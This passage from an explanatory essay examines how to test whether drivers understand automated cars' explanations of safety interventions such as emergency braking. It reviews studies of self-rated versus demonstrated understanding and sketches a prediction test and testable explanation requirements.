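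The 11 entries also aren't all separate events of the same kind. The entry from San Francisco's transport agency covers repeated stops in traffic lanes, while five others come from a single account of a hearing. One entry concerns a food delivery robot. In at least two, the problem was that the vehicle kept moving, as when a car drove away from police officers during a stop.

The summaries also don't record what the vehicles displayed or said to people nearby. The car near the shooting might have shown a phone number that nobody noticed, or nothing. Researchers would need the car's decision trace, its messages and an interview with the crew to find out whether a better explanation would have cleared the road sooner.

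## How can we tell whether a user has understood?

If the law required cars to explain their interventions, an inspector would need a way to check that the explanations work. Asking users whether they understood is the easiest method, but people are poor judges of their own understanding. It is better to test whether they can predict what the safety mechanism will do in new situations, and then whether they respond well when it acts.

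The table applies six common measures to a car that brakes automatically.

| Measure | Example | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction scale | "The explanation was satisfying." | People like the explanation | Whether it is true or taught them anything |
| Self-rated understanding | "I understand why the car braked." | People feel that they understand | Whether they do |
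| Trust scale | "I can rely on this car." | People are willing to rely on the car | Whether the car deserves it |
| Questions on the system's state | "What made the car brake just now?" | People know what happened | Whether they can apply this next time |
| Prediction | "Would the car brake here?" | People know when the mechanism acts | Whether they could use this in traffic |
| The user's actions | Does the driver brake or steer in time? | People respond well | Whether the explanation is the reason |

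Satisfaction, trust and self-rated understanding are users' opinions, while the other measures can show demonstrated understanding. Drivers in Körber and colleagues' takeover experiment and passengers in Brandt and colleagues' shuttle studies reported understanding more after an explanation, but this is evidence only of perceived understanding.

### Why people overestimate their understanding

The "illusion of explanatory depth" is the belief that one can explain how something works in more detail than one can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it. People rated how well they understood 48 everyday things, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these things work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and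 read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower scores.

People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) replicated this illusion of knowledge for devices in three studies with 607 people in total.

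Users who answer a questionnaire about an explanation may overestimate how well they understood it. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding while something is being explained to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they believe the source is an authority. Users could easily see a car's own display as an authority.

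Part of the cause may be that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works inside. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students how well they understood how 41 devices work. Half saw a photograph of each whole device, and half saw it with its parts exposed. Ratings averaged 5.37 out of 7 with the whole device and 4.22 with the parts exposed, and were higher with the whole device for 40 of the 41 devices. In a second experiment without pictures, people rated their understanding lower when given true-or-false questions about mechanisms than when given questions about functions.

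A driver who knows only that an emergency brake prevents collisions could therefore sincerely claim to understand it well. If Zemla and Corral's result carries over to safety mechanisms, a display that shows what triggers the brake might even lower the driver's self-rated understanding, by making the driver notice how much there is to know. A designer who used self-ratings to compare displays with and without the trigger condition would then choose the less informative one.

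Self-ratings still have some value. Drivers who say they are baffled probably are, and they may switch off the automatic braking. Researchers could also make the ratings more realistic by first asking people to explain in their own words why the car braked.

### Better ratings, no better awareness

Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, measured both opinions and knowledge. In an online study, they showed 225 people a 61-second video of an automated car approaching roadworks on a highway. Eight groups of 25 each saw a different display of a takeover request 11 seconds before the video ended. A ninth, baseline group saw no request, as if the automation had failed silently.

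The displays had four levels of detail, each with and without spoken messages. After the video, participants answered four questions about the scene: how many people were at the roadworks, what the speed limit was there, whether the car had overtaken a truck, and what colour the vehicle in front was.

| Main information on the display | Correct answers out of 4, without speech | With speech |
|---|---|---|
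| The need to take over, with a countdown | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| The same, with the reason | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Data such as distances, nearby vehicles and the speed limit | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| Important objects highlighted in the view of the road | 1.72 | 1.84 |
| No takeover request (baseline) | 1.72 | |

No display did significantly better than the baseline, but people who saw the displays gave higher ratings on some measures. The baseline group gave the car 2.36 out of 5 for warning them sufficiently, while the other groups gave it between 3.64 and 4.28. People who saw highlighted objects without speech rated their own situation awareness significantly higher than the baseline group did (22.5 against 16.0), yet both groups averaged 1.72 correct answers. People who saw only the request and countdown were significantly more confident than the baseline group that they could have steered through the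 roadworks, although they answered fewer questions correctly. Some ratings, such as mental workload, did not differ significantly.

Some of the better ratings simply reflected the fact that the car had given a warning. The baseline group received none and correctly reported that. The four questions were also a poor test of the explanations, because none covered why the car was handing back control. One was about the colour of the vehicle in front, which hardly matters to a driver steering round roadworks.

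The question about the speed limit was the most useful of the four, because some displays showed the limit. Among people who received no spoken messages, 16 of the 25 whose display showed distances, vehicles and the speed limit answered correctly, compared with 2 of the 25 who saw only the request and the reason. People evidently took in information that the display gave them. The experiment therefore suggests that giving drivers a reason does not make them notice more of their surroundings, but it doesn't show that they failed to understand the reason.

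Colley and colleagues conclude that announcing the need to take over is enough. This goes further than their evidence, because nobody in the experiment drove. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether participants could have steered through the roadworks.

### Do people know what went wrong?

For *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Robb, Liu and Hastie, 2023), researchers at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh asked people directly about causes. They collected 238 sets of responses to videos of a simulated inspection robot, which failed to complete its mission in five of the seven videos. They wanted to learn about people's mental models, their internal pictures of how the robot works and what it is doing.

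After each video, participants chose from a list what had happened and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read the robot's explanation and answered again. The change between the two sets of answers measures what they learned from the explanation, beyond what they could already see. The table gives the five styles of explanation, with a low battery as the example.

| Style | What the robot reported | Correctness afterwards | Confidence afterwards |
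|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only (control) | It was meant to go from Point A to Point B | Little change | Little change |
| Action | It could not follow its planned path | Slightly lower, not significant | Little change |
| Action with history | It set off, slowed to a stop and could not continue | Slightly lower, not significant | Higher |
| Cause | It was low on power after working hard, so it could not find a path | Higher | Higher |
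| Cause with history | It set off, then slowed to a stop because it was low on power | Higher | Higher |

Restating the robot's goal barely changed what people believed about the failure. This fits the argument that the goal of a journey doesn't explain why a car braked.

The most worrying result is for the action with history, which describes a sequence of events without giving a cause. People who read this style of explanation became significantly more confident, but no more accurate. An account such as "The car was driving normally, then slowed down and stopped in its lane" might have the same effect. A researcher who measured only confidence would have counted this style as a success.

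Trust was highest for explanations that gave the cause with history, and significantly higher than for the goal or the action alone. But the explanations that mentioned low power nearly stated the answer to the multiple-choice question. The improvement therefore shows that people accepted the stated cause, but it doesn't show that they could predict the robot's next failure. Robb and colleagues also note that their participants were lay people and that expert operators might prefer shorter explanations.

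### Can people predict the next decision?

Prediction is a harder test, because people have to apply what they learned to a case nobody has explained. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested prediction with a simulated app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive, based on their weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether their stomach is full.

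The 127 participants first judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another group also saw a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The third group saw only the answer. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without seeing answers or explanations.

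| Group | Correct judgements, both rounds | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group made about two more correct judgements in 40 than the group that saw just the outcome, and this was the only significant difference in accuracy. Satisfaction and trust were significantly higher with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, although the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

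These causal explanations omitted the threshold, but each counterfactual gave a value on the other side of it. A mechanistic explanation that states the threshold might therefore do better than the causal explanations in this experiment.

Warren and colleagues also found that accuracy improved between the rounds when people considered gender or a full stomach, which had only two possible values in the app, but not when they considered weight, units or time. The trigger conditions of safety mechanisms usually involve quantities such as distance and speed, so users may find them hard to learn even from good explanations.

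In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) used a similar drink-driving app and a fictional app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. In their first experiment, 177 people read 16 explained decisions and then predicted 16 new ones. Participants judged counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones, but predicted equally well with both. The research is sometimes wrongly cited as showing that counterfactual explanations improve prediction.

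In the second experiment, 173 other people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical, and their decisions did match the app's more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones. But this was only true when the correct answer was that it was safe. When it was unsafe, causal explanations worked better. Celar and Byrne suggest that people benefit from any explanation that mentions the bad outcome, such as being over the limit. Neither experiment included a group without explanations, so we can't tell whether either kind was better than none.

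In a further experiment, the researchers reversed all the apps' decisions, so that the drink-driving app was always wrong. People correctly predicted this app's decisions only 42% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, but remained confident. They seem to have predicted what a sensible app would decide and ignored what this one had been doing. With the chemicals, which they knew little about, they predicted the app's decisions correctly 52% of the time.

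A driver could make the same mistake with an emergency brake by predicting that it will do what a sensible driver would do. A good test therefore has to include situations in which the brake would act differently from a sensible driver.

### A prediction test for a car that brakes

Suppose two drivers, Ana and Ben, have read explanations of a car that brakes when the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds. They then watch 20 new clips, each of which stops just before the car either brakes or doesn't, and predict whether it will brake. It brakes after 10 of them.

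| Driver | Expects braking in the 10 clips where the car would brake | Expects braking in the 10 where it would not | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 8 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| Ben | 8 | 2 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

If the test had included only clips where the car brakes, Ana would have beaten Ben by 9 correct predictions to 8, because she expects the car to brake almost every time. Someone tossing a coin for each clip would score 11 or more about 41% of the time, but 16 or more only about 0.6% of the time. Only Ben has learned the trigger condition, at least roughly.

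The even split matters because safety interventions are rare. If the car braked in only one of the 20 clips, a driver who always predicted no braking would get 19 right without knowing anything about what triggers the braking.

The clips also have to separate drivers who know the real trigger condition from those who might have learned a simpler rule. A third driver, for example, might think the car brakes for anything within 25 metres.

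| Distance to object | Speed | Time to collision | Does the car brake? | Prediction from the 25-metre rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 15 m/s | 1.33 s | Yes | Yes |
| 20 m | 10 m/s | 2.0 s | No | Yes (wrong) |
| 36 m | 30 m/s | 1.2 s | Yes | No (wrong) |
| 40 m | 20 m/s | 2.0 s | No | No |

This driver's errors reveal the false rule, because they occur when the car is slow and close or fast and far away. The designer then knows that the explanation has to mention speed. To check whether the driver is relying on common sense, the test could add a clip in which the car brakes for a plastic bag because its sensors treat the bag as an object. A sensible driver wouldn't brake there. Clips close to the threshold are less useful, since no driver can see the difference between 1.45 and 1.55 seconds.

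Some drivers should take the test without reading an explanation. If they average 15 and those who read one average 16, people learned very little from the explanation. Testing the same people again a month later would show whether they remember the explanation.

### What the test misses

Ben made his predictions at a desk, with no danger and no hurry. On the road, he might still freeze when the car brakes, or steer into another lane. A driver who has five seconds to start braking for a stationary lorry but spends six thinking about the reason for the takeover request will hit it.

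Ben's score also doesn't show whether he knows what to do after the car stops, how long the stop will last or whether anything is broken. It doesn't show how he will use his knowledge either. For example, an F-16 pilot who used the ground collision system's chevrons to judge how low to fly might score very well on a prediction test.

To find out how people respond, researchers have to watch them act, usually in a simulator. Colley and colleagues describe two broad kinds of takeover measure: how soon the driver responds, and how good the response is, judged by speed, time to collision, lane position and crashes. These measures matter most for safety, but on their own they are weak evidence of understanding, since a skilled driver who sees the lorry can avoid it without any explanation. It would help to test the same people on both prediction and takeover. If drivers predict well but take over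 badly, they may need practice or a shorter message. If they do badly at both, the explanation probably needs work.

### Deciding in advance what an explanation must achieve

Engineers normally write down what a brake must do before they build it, and some researchers want to treat explanations in the same way. Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues, in *Explain It for Safety*, propose a method for deciding what to explain, when and to whom so that the explanation reduces risk. In their main example, an automated car meets a sudden obstacle and has three dangerous options: brake and hit the obstacle, drive into the roadside border, or enter the oncoming lane, where another car is approaching. The method tests whether an explanation to the other car could make the last option safe enough. The method has four steps:

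1. The engineers specify the outcome they want, such as the other car keeping to the right side of its lane, and how confident they need to be that it will happen.
2. They list who might be controlling the other car. It could be automated and certified to cooperate, automated but uncertified, or driven by a human.
3. They work out in which of these cases the risk would be too high without an explanation.
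4. They ask whether a perfect explanation, which the recipient receives instantly and fully understands, would reduce the risk enough.

If even a perfect explanation would not help, the engineers need a different safety measure, and knowing this could save them from designing a useless display. If a perfect explanation would help, they still have to replace it with a realistic one, which is much harder when the recipient is human. Schwammberger and colleagues require explanations for people to be clear and simple, relevant and well timed, and suited to the recipient. They don't set a figure for any of these requirements, and their example gives the required confidence only as "X".

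Their method also judges an explanation by its effect on behaviour, not by whether the user understood it. For a cyclist about to join the road in front of a car that can't stop, they prefer "Don't merge!" to a longer message that includes the reason. This is sensible, but a cyclist who obeys it may not know why the car couldn't stop.

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) makes understanding a requirement. Its nine requirements cover matters such as presentation, content, timing and correctness. Under the requirement called "goodness", an explanation must be correct and measurably help its recipients understand. The paper's definition of an explanation includes the same conditions, so a soothing but false message would not count as one. However, the paper does not specify how to measure understanding or how much of it is enough.

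Neither paper reports a test on people. Leue and colleagues drew their requirements from earlier literature and checked them against two imagined traffic situations. Schwammberger and colleagues suggest a user study in a simulator as a next step. The requirements are a reasonable list of things to consider, but there is no evidence yet that meeting them helps anybody understand more or drive more safely.

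A requirement that somebody could test would need numbers. For the braking car, it might look like this:

| Part | Invented requirement |
|---|---|
| What | The display reports what the sensors registered, the time to collision and the 1.5-second threshold |
| When | Once the car has stopped or the driver has been driving steadily for a minute |
| To whom | The driver |
| To what effect | After three such explanations, at least 80% of drivers score 15 or more out of 20 on the prediction test, and they respond to later interventions in a simulator at least as safely as drivers who received none |

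Ben would pass and Ana would fail. A driver who guessed would have only about a 2% chance of passing. The inspector would also have to give the prediction test to drivers who had seen no explanations. If 78% of them passed, the car's maker could meet the 80% target with a display that taught drivers almost nothing.
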